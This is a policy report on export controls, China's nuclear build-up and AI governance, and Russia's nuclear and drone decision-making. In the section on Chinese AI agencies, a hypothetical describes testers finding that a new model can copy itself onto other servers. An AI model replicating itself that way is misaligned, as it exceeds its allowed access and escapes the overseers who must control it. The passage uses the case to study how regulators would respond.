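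A more common complaint is that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which later controls could not reach. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Supporters reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. One good piece of evidence for this is that China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington lifted its own restrictions on it in July 2025. The controls probably sped up a policy that already existed. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, China will still have far less computing power than the United States for the rest of the decade, but what happens after that is unknown.

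Self-reliance could also affect the risk of war over Taiwan. China loses less from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it has already lost access to their best products. Supporters can point out that China's wider economy still depends on imported chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

Critics also fear that denial will end the contact that other safety work depends on. Recent events support this fear less than one might expect. The remote-computing rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. But Chinese engineers could still have become less willing to share anything useful, and outsiders would not easily notice.

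The gravest worry about denying Russia technology is that a shortage of precise conventional missiles may lead it to rely more on nuclear threats. When Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert in February 2022, he named Western sanctions among his reasons. But he also cited hostile statements by NATO leaders, and he was trying to keep other countries out of a war he had just started, so he would probably have made the threat without sanctions. Denial also hasn't left Russia short of missiles. Critics can't easily argue both that sanctions failed to cut missile production and that they made Russia more dangerous by causing a missile shortage.

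A less familiar danger is that denying Russia missile electronics could also make it harder to maintain the radars and satellites that warn of an attack, which use similar parts. An ageing warning system is more likely to produce a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. Western governments could exempt parts for warning systems, but to be sure that the parts did not end up in missiles, they would need to see where Russia installed them, and Russia is very unlikely to allow that.

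## Who decides on security technology in China, and what is not known

Anyone who offers a government advice or a bargain, or denies it chips, is guessing how its leaders will react. Outsiders can count China's nuclear missile silos in satellite images but disagree about why Xi Jinping wanted them. Chinese agencies publish many of their rules and plans for AI, yet it is hard to tell who in Beijing would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

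The formal rule for using nuclear weapons is fairly clear. *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) names two bodies that must agree before China puts its nuclear weapons on alert or launches them: the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Xi leads both bodies.

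Outsiders know much less about how China decides what to build. Cunningham wrote that foreign policymakers and scholars did not know why Beijing was modernising its arsenal so quickly. CSIS's *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*, a podcast episode with two American specialists, says that China had announced no reason for it.

### How large the build-up is

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's stockpile at about 290 warheads in 2019. SIPRI's yearbook chapter, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), puts it at about 620 by January 2026. In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gave a figure of about 600, with more in production. The last two estimates share their main authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

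Estimates of the arsenal's starting size differ more. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) notes that the Pentagon put the arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2024. By that count it tripled in four years, while Zhang's figures show it slightly more than doubling in about six years.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, considers this increasingly plausible, although the Pentagon also found that production had slowed in 2024. China would have to add about 76 warheads a year to get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 in 2025. Korda thinks further growth will probably require more plutonium, which new reactors could supply. Zhang thinks a shortage of nuclear material constrains China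 less than people often assume.

The most visible part of the build-up is three silo fields in the deserts of northern China, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Foreign researchers found them in 2021, and they have room for about 320 intercontinental missiles. Silos added at older sites bring the total to 350 new launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

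In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields with commercial satellites, had not found enough evidence to confirm this. Any missiles in the silos may not carry nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda think that China keeps most of its warheads in storage and that up to 34 may be deployed.

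### Four reasons to doubt a military explanation

Many experts think China is responding to American weapons that threaten its ability to strike back. Zhao gives four reasons for thinking that this was not the main cause:

1. Speed. Despite the gradual pace of American improvements, China started three huge silo fields at about the same time. It had previously introduced new weapons step by step, which left time to test and improve them.
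2. The choice of silos. If missile defence was the main worry, China had cheaper answers, such as decoys, manoeuvrable missiles and launches from directions that American radars cover poorly. Russia has the same worry and chose mainly to develop new kinds of missile.
3. The surprise of Chinese experts, who had seen a need for only modest improvements.
4. The official denials. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later said China was only making its arsenal safer and more reliable. If American weapons were the cause, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

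The denials are the weakest evidence, because a government halfway through building its silos has reason to keep quiet whatever its motive for building them. Zhao also thinks Beijing was stalling. CNAS's *Assessing China's Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025) suggests another reason, which is that Beijing may value its reputation, especially in developing countries, as a power that avoids American- and Russian-style build-ups.

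The experts' surprise shows that nobody consulted them. But the armed forces could still have had a technical case that they kept to themselves.

The choice of silos is harder to interpret, because extra missiles help against both a first strike and missile defences. Suppose an American attack destroyed nine-tenths of China's long-range missiles, and American interceptors then stopped ten of the survivors. With 100 missiles, China would have ten left and none would get through. With 400, it would have 40 left and 30 would get through. Decoys might defeat the interceptors more cheaply, as Zhao argues, but they can't protect missiles on the ground from a first strike.

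The remaining argument, about speed, is Zhao's best. Something seems to have changed in Beijing, and a slow improvement in American weapons cannot easily explain it.

### How Xi's orders become missiles

Zhao thinks the change came from Xi. In December 2012, soon after becoming Party leader, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful". Earlier leaders had rarely used that word for it and had usually spoken of a lean and effective force. At the end of 2015 Xi made the missile force a full service, the Rocket Force, and in 2016 he told it to speed up its development. In March 2021 he ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" building strategic deterrent systems. The Party's plan from the previous autumn had called for such systems but had not used the word "accelerate".

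The accelerating language fits Zhao's view that Xi wanted the weapons mainly for their political weight. Mao Zedong reasoned similarly in 1964. He could have delayed China's first nuclear test until the country was closer to having usable weapons, leaving its enemies less time to attack the exposed programme, but he went ahead early because he thought the main purpose of a bomb was to scare people.

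Chinese leaders usually give general directions on defence, such as an instruction to become powerful, and leave details such as how many warheads to build to officials. Because Xi demands absolute loyalty, those officials have good reason to do more than he seems to want rather than less. The Rocket Force, navy, air force and arms industry can all present their own projects as what he asked for.

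Earlier leaders restrained the armed forces. Deng Xiaoping put economic growth ahead of military spending, and in the 1980s China chose not to deploy the neutron bomb. Under Xi, the armed forces have a political mandate that protects their choices from outside criticism. Some senior civilian experts doubted that building so many missile silos was wise, and they worried that putting several warheads on each missile would make the nuclear balance less stable. The military's view prevailed, and the experts eventually stopped voicing their doubts.

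The community of experts is also shrinking. In *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, Leveringhaus describes how Chinese weapons scientists and academics once contributed to national debates on nuclear strategy and helped get China to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. Many of the senior experts are now reaching retirement age. Their younger colleagues work in universities where Party committees have more control, and may face trouble over what they say to foreigners. Zhao found that secrecy rules discourage Chinese nuclear experts from discussing even public information with one another, so some know less about parts of China's programme than foreigners do.

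If Zhao is right, China's new forces may not follow a single coherent plan. For example, the Rocket Force now uses slogans about fighting and winning wars, yet Chinese experts have hardly discussed what winning a nuclear war would mean. The slogans may just be meant to show loyalty to Xi, who has told all the armed forces to prepare for combat. A foreign analyst who mistook the slogans for doctrine could conclude that China's strategy is more aggressive than it is.

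Much of the evidence about Xi's private thinking is second-hand. One important source is a 2014 article in which a professor at a missile force college recounted what Xi had told officers two years earlier. CNAS concludes that Xi probably thinks nuclear weapons bring prestige and are becoming more relevant, but that his view of what they can achieve is less clear. Zhao writes that senior officials have also never explained how a larger arsenal would make Washington more accommodating on trade or political criticism.

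### The case that China is responding to American weapons

Zhang's explanation begins with China's main adversary, which in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. China judged its nuclear force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities. It had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, so it needed a force that could survive an American attack and get past American defences.

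This is a good answer to the argument from speed. If China had left itself exposed to the United States for decades, it had a lot of catching up to do, so its build-up could be much larger than any recent improvement in American weapons. It would also explain China's muted response to Reagan's missile defence plans.

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) emphasises a different fear, that the United States would use a few less powerful nuclear weapons in a war. People in China worry about this more because the United States has developed such weapons and the balance of conventional forces in the region has shifted. If China were winning a war over Taiwan and the United States used one small nuclear weapon against the Chinese fleet, China could threaten to destroy American cities. But doing so would invite the destruction of its own cities, so Washington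 might not believe the threat. A small, accurate Chinese weapon would make a limited reply possible.

Zhao accepts that this fear may explain China's interest in accurate regional missiles, but it doesn't explain hundreds of intercontinental missiles, which would have no direct role in a limited exchange around Taiwan.

Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, compare six models of what China might be trying to do. In Cheng's summary, they suggest that China wants to be sure of surviving a first strike and to have better options if the United States uses nuclear weapons in a limited way. They think China could eventually try to match the American arsenal if its leaders decide that a great power needs to.

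Such comparisons are useful because each aim calls for different weapons. The table below applies this idea to five possible aims.

| Possible aim | What China would need | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|
| Survive a first strike | More launchers and faster warning | 350 new launchers, and satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch |
| Get past missile defences | Decoys, manoeuvrable missiles or more warheads | Many new missiles that can carry several warheads |
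| Answer limited American nuclear use | Accurate regional missiles with small warheads | The DF-26 missile, and a Pentagon estimate that China probably wants warheads below 10 kilotons |
| Gain political weight | A large force that rivals can see | New missiles on parade in September 2025, but official denials about the silos |
| Match the United States | Thousands of warheads | About 620 |

Only the last aim fits badly with what outsiders have found. The others overlap so much that outsiders can't tell them apart by counting weapons. A new silo, for example, could serve the first two aims and also impress Washington.

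More recent studies have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Cheng concluded in December 2025 that China probably does not seek parity with the United States and still seems to follow its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, though its leaders might abandon that policy if they faced an existential threat. Cheng also warns that Chinese military writings do not necessarily reflect the leaders' views. Leveringhaus thinks domestic politics may help explain why the build-up came so late, given that Chinese officials had been complaining about American missile defence since the 1990s. Zhang, writing in December 2026, still considers American weapons the main reason for the build-up.

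Zhao and Zhang reach different headline conclusions, but both trace the main decisions to roughly 2014–16 and think China's leaders had come to expect more trouble from the United States. The most plausible combination of their explanations is that Xi's view of the United States set the timing and urgency, while military worries shaped many of the weapons China built.

Zhang and Zhao differ on what might slow the nuclear build-up. Zhang thinks its eventual size will depend heavily on which missile defences and first-strike weapons Washington builds. If so, American limits on those systems could keep it smaller. On Zhao's account, Xi wants political acceptance first, so technical limits would achieve less. But Zhao also thinks Xi is probably deciding step by step instead of working towards a fixed number of warheads, and that foreign engagement could therefore matter more than many analysts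 assume.

### Who handles AI

AI policy involves many more agencies. China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the organs of government, so the agency that publishes a rule may not be the one with the final say. Sheehan divides the main civilian roles as follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates. It writes and enforces most of the binding rules, and companies must register many models with it and have them tested before release.
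- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates. It also leads the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large research projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology provides technical support, with subordinate institutes that test products and write industry standards.
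- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates. Its arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

The regulator's tests were at first mostly political, meant to stop chatbots and recommendation systems from undermining China's controls on online content. In the past two years or so, the regulator and the bodies under it have also started addressing AI-assisted hacking, psychological harm and risks from AI agents. One of those bodies helped publish a risk framework that covers loss of control.

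The planning agency's role is the least clear. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders were alarmed at how far behind they were and asked the agency to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, but one sign of it is that since mid-2023 the agency has appeared second among the signatories of important AI regulations. Sheehan has also heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it. It is still unclear whether the agency can overrule a ministry or only call meetings.

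In a hypothetical case, testers at a Shanghai laboratory find that a company's new model can copy itself onto other servers. They tell the cyberspace regulator, which could in principle hold up the model's registration. An institute under the industry ministry disputes the test. The planning agency wants factories to start using the model, and the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, wants to know whether the model can break into foreign networks. If the agencies can't agree, the decision goes up to senior Party leaders, who may have to choose between two conflicting technical reports that they cannot judge themselves.

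The Central Military Commission has a science and technology commission, which since 2018 has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen, Chongqing and Xi'an. The groups look for commercial inventions with military uses and put the inventors in touch with military units. Asia Society describes this as a parallel channel through which the armed forces can track frontier AI and send their own assessments to the top leadership. A civilian official who discusses AI safety with foreigners may not know what those assessments contain.

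Little is publicly known about how any nuclear-armed state uses AI in its nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda think AI now contributes to many of these systems, but assume it mostly does support work such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routinely monitoring nuclear forces. China has agreed in principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

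A new warning system could make that principle harder to uphold. According to the Pentagon assessment that Korda summarises, Chinese satellites can reportedly alert a command centre within three to four minutes of a missile's launch, and ground radars can then check the alert. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If China plans to fire back before the missile lands, its officers will have perhaps 20 minutes to do so, which gives them a strong incentive to let software sort the data. Cheng is unsure how much checking China will require before such a launch, or how much authority it will delegate.

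### The expertise-authority gap

No Chinese agency can both judge how dangerous an advanced model is and decide what to do about it. The cyberspace regulator has authority, but most of its experience is with political content. Research institutes can test for dangerous abilities but can't order a company to stop. The planning agency has power over money and policy, but it mainly promotes growth. Asia Society also points out that Chinese testers seem to lack the close links with security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions.

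The United States has a similar problem. CAISI has tested models from the leading American companies, but only by voluntary agreement, and it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in the job. Chinese and American testers could therefore meet and reach a sensible agreement that neither group has the power to carry out.

Foreigners tend to meet the Chinese participants with the least authority, partly because China has traditionally conducted most diplomacy through government ministries, while the Party holds political power. The foreign ministry is used to dealing with outsiders, but it lacks the rank to direct the planning agency or the armed forces, and it relies on universities and think tanks for much of its AI expertise. The officials who know the most about security technology also have the most secrets to protect, which is partly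 why academics are easier to invite.

As an invented example of how strong this filter can be, suppose ten officials shape a policy and each spends one day a year with foreigners, while 200 experts each spend 20 days. Only ten of the 4,010 person-days of contact, or about one in 400, are then with someone who shapes the policy. The foreigners may learn in accurate detail what Chinese experts think and still know very little about what China will do, as seems to have happened with the missile silos.

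Even official talks can leave out important people. Sheehan lists five government bodies and a Party foreign affairs commission in the Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, but no military body. The American delegation came from the White House's National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments, so the Pentagon wasn't there either.

The experts are still useful contacts. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, have signed statements with Western scientists on limits that AI should not cross. Asia Society thinks people like them are the most likely source of the working-level knowledge and trust that official talks will need. They could help design a test, though someone else would have to make it compulsory.

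A warning about AI could reach Xi by several paths. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission above the cyberspace regulator, so Asia Society expects the regulator's threat assessments to move quickly towards the top. Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the commission that the science ministry serves. Xi has also heard from scientists directly. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured on AI to a Politburo study session, where Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

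But a path does not guarantee that an unwelcome message will get through. According to Zhao, most of China's policy elite privately recognised the damage done by the zero-COVID policy, but public health experts could not challenge it because Xi had endorsed it. Xi also wants China to lead in AI, so a report that China should delay its best model would be much harder to send upwards than a report that criminals could use a model for hacking. The remedy for hacking is better security, which is easily compatible with Xi's aim.

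### What the military purges changed

Xi has removed many of the people who built and ran China's new nuclear forces. In 2023 the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and two deputies lost their posts, and a former commander, Zhou Yaning, was also purged. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chair of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Houbin, the naval officer Xi had brought in to replace Li.

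In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chair of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. By that month, only two of the commission's seven members from 2022 had avoided both removal and investigation: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who ran its anti-corruption work.

The purges also affected military science. Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission from 2016 to 2021, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' membership list in March 2026. Asia Society finds that the local rapid response groups have apparently kept working.

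The official explanation for most of the removals is corruption, and there is some evidence that it did damage. Korda reports that the Pentagon believes corrupt purchasing contributed to faults such as missile silo lids that did not work properly. Zhao adds that some faults may have come from the pressure to build so much so quickly. The Pentagon also thinks the investigations have very likely put the armed forces' effectiveness at risk in the short term. Leveringhaus sees a political purpose too, since the campaign tightens Party control and punishes suspected disloyalty.

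None of this seems to have stopped the build-up. SIPRI's warhead estimate kept rising, and the Pentagon reported filled silos more than two years after the first Rocket Force removals. The build-up apparently does not depend on particular commanders, which fits Zhao's view that Xi is driving it.

The effect on decisions in a crisis is more worrying. Two bodies must agree to a nuclear launch, but a commission reduced to Xi and one other member would hardly be an independent check. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may also be afraid to report that a missile is faulty or that a plan won't work. But the investigations may have given Xi a more accurate picture of the Rocket Force than its old commanders did. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

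The purges have made it riskier for foreign governments to rely on personal contacts. In August 2024, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan had a rare meeting in Beijing with Zhang Youxia, one of China's top generals, who was under investigation seventeen months later.

### What is documented, inferred and unknown

In this table, documented claims rest on official texts, public statements, announced decisions or satellite images. Inferred claims are conclusions that specialists draw from incomplete evidence. The last column lists questions that the public evidence reviewed here doesn't settle.

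| Subject | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the arsenal | Three new silo fields | About 620 warheads, with missiles in more than 100 of the new silos | How many warheads Xi eventually wants |
| Reasons for the build-up | Xi's orders to strengthen nuclear forces and speed up the work | A mixture of political ambition, fear of a first strike and preparation for limited nuclear use | How much each reason mattered |
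| What Xi thinks nuclear weapons can achieve | In 2016 Xi called them a pillar of China's great-power status | Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington more accommodating | How Xi thinks this would work, and what Xi would risk in a crisis |
| Whether AI warnings reach Xi | Xi has spoken publicly about AI risks | The regulator's assessments probably travel quickly through Cai Qi | Which warnings Xi has seen, and whether Xi takes loss of control seriously |
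| How the military limits AI in command | China's agreement that humans should control nuclear use | AI mostly does support work | How much checking and delegation the new warning system will involve |
| How the planning agency coordinates AI policy | It co-signs major regulations and leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | A vice-chair may lead a working group from across the government | Whether it can settle disputes between agencies |
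| Effects of the purges | The removal or investigation of most of the 2022 Central Military Commission | Short-term disruption and more fear among officers | Whether Xi now gets better or worse information |

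## Who decides on security technology in Russia, and what is not known

Vladimir Putin makes the final decisions on Russia's nuclear weapons, as Xi Jinping does on China's. Unlike China, Russia has no ruling party that directs the state, so outsiders can't follow official thinking through party plans and congresses. They rely on presidential decrees, televised meetings, satellite images and occasional leaks, from which they can learn who holds each office but much less about whose advice Putin takes.

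### The formal bodies

Six institutions share the main decisions:

- The president commands the armed forces, approves nuclear doctrine and appoints the top officials in the other bodies.
- The Security Council advises the president, who chairs it. Its permanent members include the defence and foreign ministers and the heads of the intelligence services. Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, became its secretary in May 2024.
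- The General Staff plans and directs military operations, including nuclear ones. Valery Gerasimov has led it since 2012.
- The defence ministry, under the economist Andrei Belousov, runs the forces and buys their weapons. One of its departments maintains and transports the nuclear warheads.
- The Military-Industrial Commission coordinates weapons programmes between the ministries and the manufacturers. Putin has chaired it since 2014.
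- Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, designs and builds warheads. It also sells power stations abroad, so it has more foreign contacts than most of the weapons industry.

Specialists believe that only Putin, Belousov and Gerasimov have the briefcases that can authorise a nuclear launch. An order from Putin also needs a signature from one of the other two, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), which cites the Norwegian scholar Kristin Ven Bruusgaard. Putin can dismiss both men, so this is a weak check, though a reluctant general could still cause a delay.

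Putin broadened the published conditions for nuclear use in November 2024. The 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in jeopardy. The new one requires a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear whether the armed forces have changed their actual plans.

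### Whose advice counts

On 21 February 2022, Russian television showed Putin asking the members of the Security Council, one by one, whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When the foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, fumbled his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly. Russia invaded three days later. Many specialists infer that Putin makes the biggest decisions with a few trusted people, then uses the council to make everyone else share responsibility. The broadcast fits that view, but the Kremlin staged it, and a real argument could have taken place in private beforehand.

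Experts outside the government sometimes reach Putin too. At a public forum in October 2023, the political scientist Sergei Karaganov urged him to lower the threshold for nuclear use. Putin answered that he saw no need, but he changed Russia's nuclear doctrine about a year later. If Karaganov helped persuade him, the case would fit Evangelista's theory, which allows for a hawk winning over the leader of a closed state. However, Putin announced the changes while Western governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, and that debate explains the timing better.

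Outsiders also cannot easily tell how accurate Putin's information is. The Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile, was due to enter service in 2018. It had made only one known successful flight before May 2026, yet officials repeatedly announced that it was nearly ready, and in 2022 the head of its design bureau said that factories were already mass-producing it. In December 2025 the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, announced that the last new Yars missile had gone into its silo at a base near Kozelsk. Three months later, Kristensen and colleagues found on satellite images that work on two of the silos had not begun.

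These were public statements, and Putin may receive franker reports in private. If he doesn't, a foreign analyst with commercial satellite images could know more about some Russian missile bases than Putin does.

### What the war changed

Before the invasion, the state directed most development of new military technology. In 2021 Katarzyna Zysk, a specialist at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, described serious structural weaknesses in this state-led system, including corruption. Such a system is poorly suited to developing small drones, because electronic jamming can make a design useless within weeks.

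The Russian army was short of small drones when it invaded Ukraine, and volunteers helped fill the gap. They raised money online, bought Chinese parts and assembled drones that a pilot steers into a target by video. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military robotics, has followed many of these groups. A unit at the front tells a workshop what failed, the workshop alters the next batch, and the defence ministry may learn of the change only after soldiers are using it. One small centre in Novgorod built a drone that trails a thin optical fibre, so jammers cannot block its link to the pilot. Russian troops used it heavily against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region from 2024, and both armies now use many drones of this type.

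The ministry has since tried to take control. In 2024 it founded Rubikon, a centre that develops drones and sends its own crews to the front, and in 2025 it made drone forces a separate branch of the military. These efforts caused friction. In September 2024 two well-known drone operators died in an infantry assault after their commander broke up their unit. They had recorded a video blaming him, and the outcry led Belousov to order an inquiry.

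Battlefield AI could spread in the same way, through many small choices by engineers and units. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer that component sanctions had evidently not kept out of Russia. The recovered hardware is good evidence of what the drone carried, but not of how often its software chose a target without a person. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, has noted a gap between Russia's ambitions for military AI and its demonstrated abilities, which is a reason to be careful with such reports.

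While drones developed quickly, some nuclear programmes slowed. Russia has said since 2023 that it has replaced about 90% of its Soviet-era intercontinental missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the war may have taken up the industrial capacity needed to replace the rest. The air force was due to receive four modernised Tu-160 bombers in 2025 but had only two by early January 2026.

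Outsiders who want to influence Russian military AI have a different problem from those concerned with nuclear weapons. They may need to affect how hundreds of workshops operate, and even a promise from Putin might not change what all of them do.

### What Russia says about human control

Russia accepts in general terms that people should remain responsible for weapons that use AI. The defence ministry said so in a 2022 policy paper, which it later shared at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But Russia wants each state to decide what control means. Su and colleagues report that Russia considers it inappropriate for those talks to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement" or any notion of "meaningful" control. Without a common measure of control, Russia can claim that people remain responsible whatever its weapons do.

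Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear command. The best available statement comes from Karakaev, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that the missile forces had not yet fully studied even the AI they were introducing for some routine tasks. Su and colleagues also cite studies by Bendett and by the Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov, which found that Russian experts broadly agree that people should make the decision.

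Karakaev's reason is reassuring for now, but a commander who objects to AI because it is unreliable may change his mind when it improves. Outsiders could learn from asking Russian officers whether they would still want a human to make the decision even if the software were reliable.

### Burevestnik and Poseidon

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear-powered engine, and Poseidon is a torpedo driven by a small reactor. Both can carry nuclear warheads and have practically unlimited range. According to Chatham House, Poseidon can reportedly dive to about a kilometre, deeper than existing crewed submarines can follow. Putin has said Poseidon could attack aircraft carriers and coastal targets.

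The public record begins in November 2015, when Russian television filmed an official at a meeting with Putin holding a page that described the torpedo, then called Status-6. The page, apparently shown by mistake, named the submarine design bureau Rubin as the developer. Putin announced both weapons in March 2018.

Most accounts of what came next come from the Russian government. Gerasimov told Putin that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025, according to The New Times' *In Russia, tests were conducted on the cruise missile «Burevestnik»* (2025). A few days later, Putin said that a Poseidon had left a submarine and started its reactor. At an awards ceremony in November, he said that all plans for the weapons were on track. The Kyiv Independent notes that outsiders have verified little about the state of either weapon.

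Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed Burevestnik tests. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range killed five scientists from Rosatom's weapons laboratory at Sarov. Kristensen and colleagues report that two soldiers also died and that the explosion happened during an attempt to recover a missile lost at sea, whereas the Arms Control Association writes that a prototype exploded on an offshore platform. Satellite images show a probable Burevestnik base beside a warhead store north of Moscow, where builders had finished four of nine suspected launcher garages by March 2026. Poseidon did not seem to be operational by then either.

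Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. At that speed, Burevestnik would need about eight hours to fly directly from its probable base to Washington, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. Burevestnik would therefore be a poor choice for a surprise attack. It makes more sense as a retaliatory weapon that could approach from an unexpected direction and go around missile defences.

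Putin has given missile defence as the reason for building both weapons, citing the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* contrasts this with his statement in 2001 that Russia already had an effective way to overcome such defences. The two claims are compatible, if in some tension, because Russia could have been safe from the defences of 2001 and still have worried about what the United States would build without the treaty's limits. Putin also had reason to sound calm in 2001 because he could not stop the withdrawal.

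A second explanation is cost. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the government revived Soviet ideas for nuclear-powered weapons because it wanted something powerful and cheaper than more ordinary missiles. By 2018 it had stopped work on a missile carried by train and on another called Rubezh. The existing arms treaty covered both of these missiles but not nuclear-powered weapons. Yet the Russian business outlet The Bell, quoted by The Moscow Times (2025), calls Burevestnik "an extremely expensive" weapon of doubtful value. Both accounts can be true, since military projects often cost far more than promised.

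The laboratories may also have persuaded Putin to back a weapon that the armed forces had not asked for. Putin said after the October 2025 test that the military still had to work out how to use Burevestnik, more than seven years after he had announced it. Officers who had asked for the missile would presumably have known what they wanted it for. But this evidence depends on how his words are translated. The Arms Control Association refers to a "mode of employment", while Euromaidan Press' *Russian envoy in US says Trump is briefed on 14,000 km-range Burevestnik* has "methods of deployment", which could just mean where to put the launchers. The Russian word he used, *primenenie*, normally means "use".

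There is a Soviet precedent for this mixture of motives. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein 2026) recounts that work on a laser-armed space platform had fallen behind until 1983, when Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan gave Soviet designers a new argument for the project and work picked up. Something similar probably happened with Burevestnik and Poseidon, but no public document shows who first proposed them to Putin or whether any general objected.

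What outsiders could achieve depends on why Russia builds these weapons. If the main reason is fear of missile defence, American limits on Golden Dome, a planned shield that would include interceptors in space, might slow the work. If the main reason is the laboratories' own interests, the same limits would remove one argument for the weapons, and the laboratories would look for another. Putin's personal commitment is now a further obstacle. TASS's *Burevestnik, Poseidon creation has historical significance for entire XXI century* quotes him telling the designers that their work would ensure strategic parity for decades.

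### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone who could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, better known abroad as the Dead Hand, to ensure it would still happen. Most public knowledge of the system comes from former Soviet officers and designers who talked to foreigners after the Cold War, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the missile forces' communications. *Mad science dead man hand* (2009), a blog's copy of a magazine article based partly on interviews with him, dates the system to the mid-1980s.

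Yarynich described a sequence like this:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Sensors on the ground look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an attack, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it assumes that someone in command is alive and eventually shuts down.
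4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to act, it launches special rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

In this account, people switch Perimeter on and make the final decision, though popular descriptions often call it automatic. Other former insiders have said that designers considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership did not adopt it.

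Yarynich explained Perimeter as a way to give leaders time to check whether an alarm is false. A leader who sees a possible attack on the screen has only minutes to fire before the missiles might be destroyed, but can wait if Perimeter is switched on. This explanation is more convincing than deterrence, because it would be strange for Moscow to keep the system secret if its main purpose had been to frighten Washington. The extra time could still be useful today. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025, and a leader with fewer working radars has more reason to doubt what the others show.

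However, Perimeter or its crew could start a war by mistake. The crew would have to decide whether to launch while cut off in a bunker and under terrible pressure. Suppose that in a severe crisis Perimeter lowers the chance that a leader fires on a false alarm from 1% to 0.5%. It then makes the world safer only if the chance of the system or its crew starting a war by mistake is below 0.5%. Nobody outside Russia can estimate how much Perimeter reduces the first risk or how large the second is.

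Yarynich knew the Soviet system from the inside, but he left the service decades ago and died in 2012. Retellings have also introduced mistakes. The hobbyist page *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System* describes the "new" leader Yuri Andropov giving him a post in 1984, but Andropov came to power in 1982 and died in February 1984.

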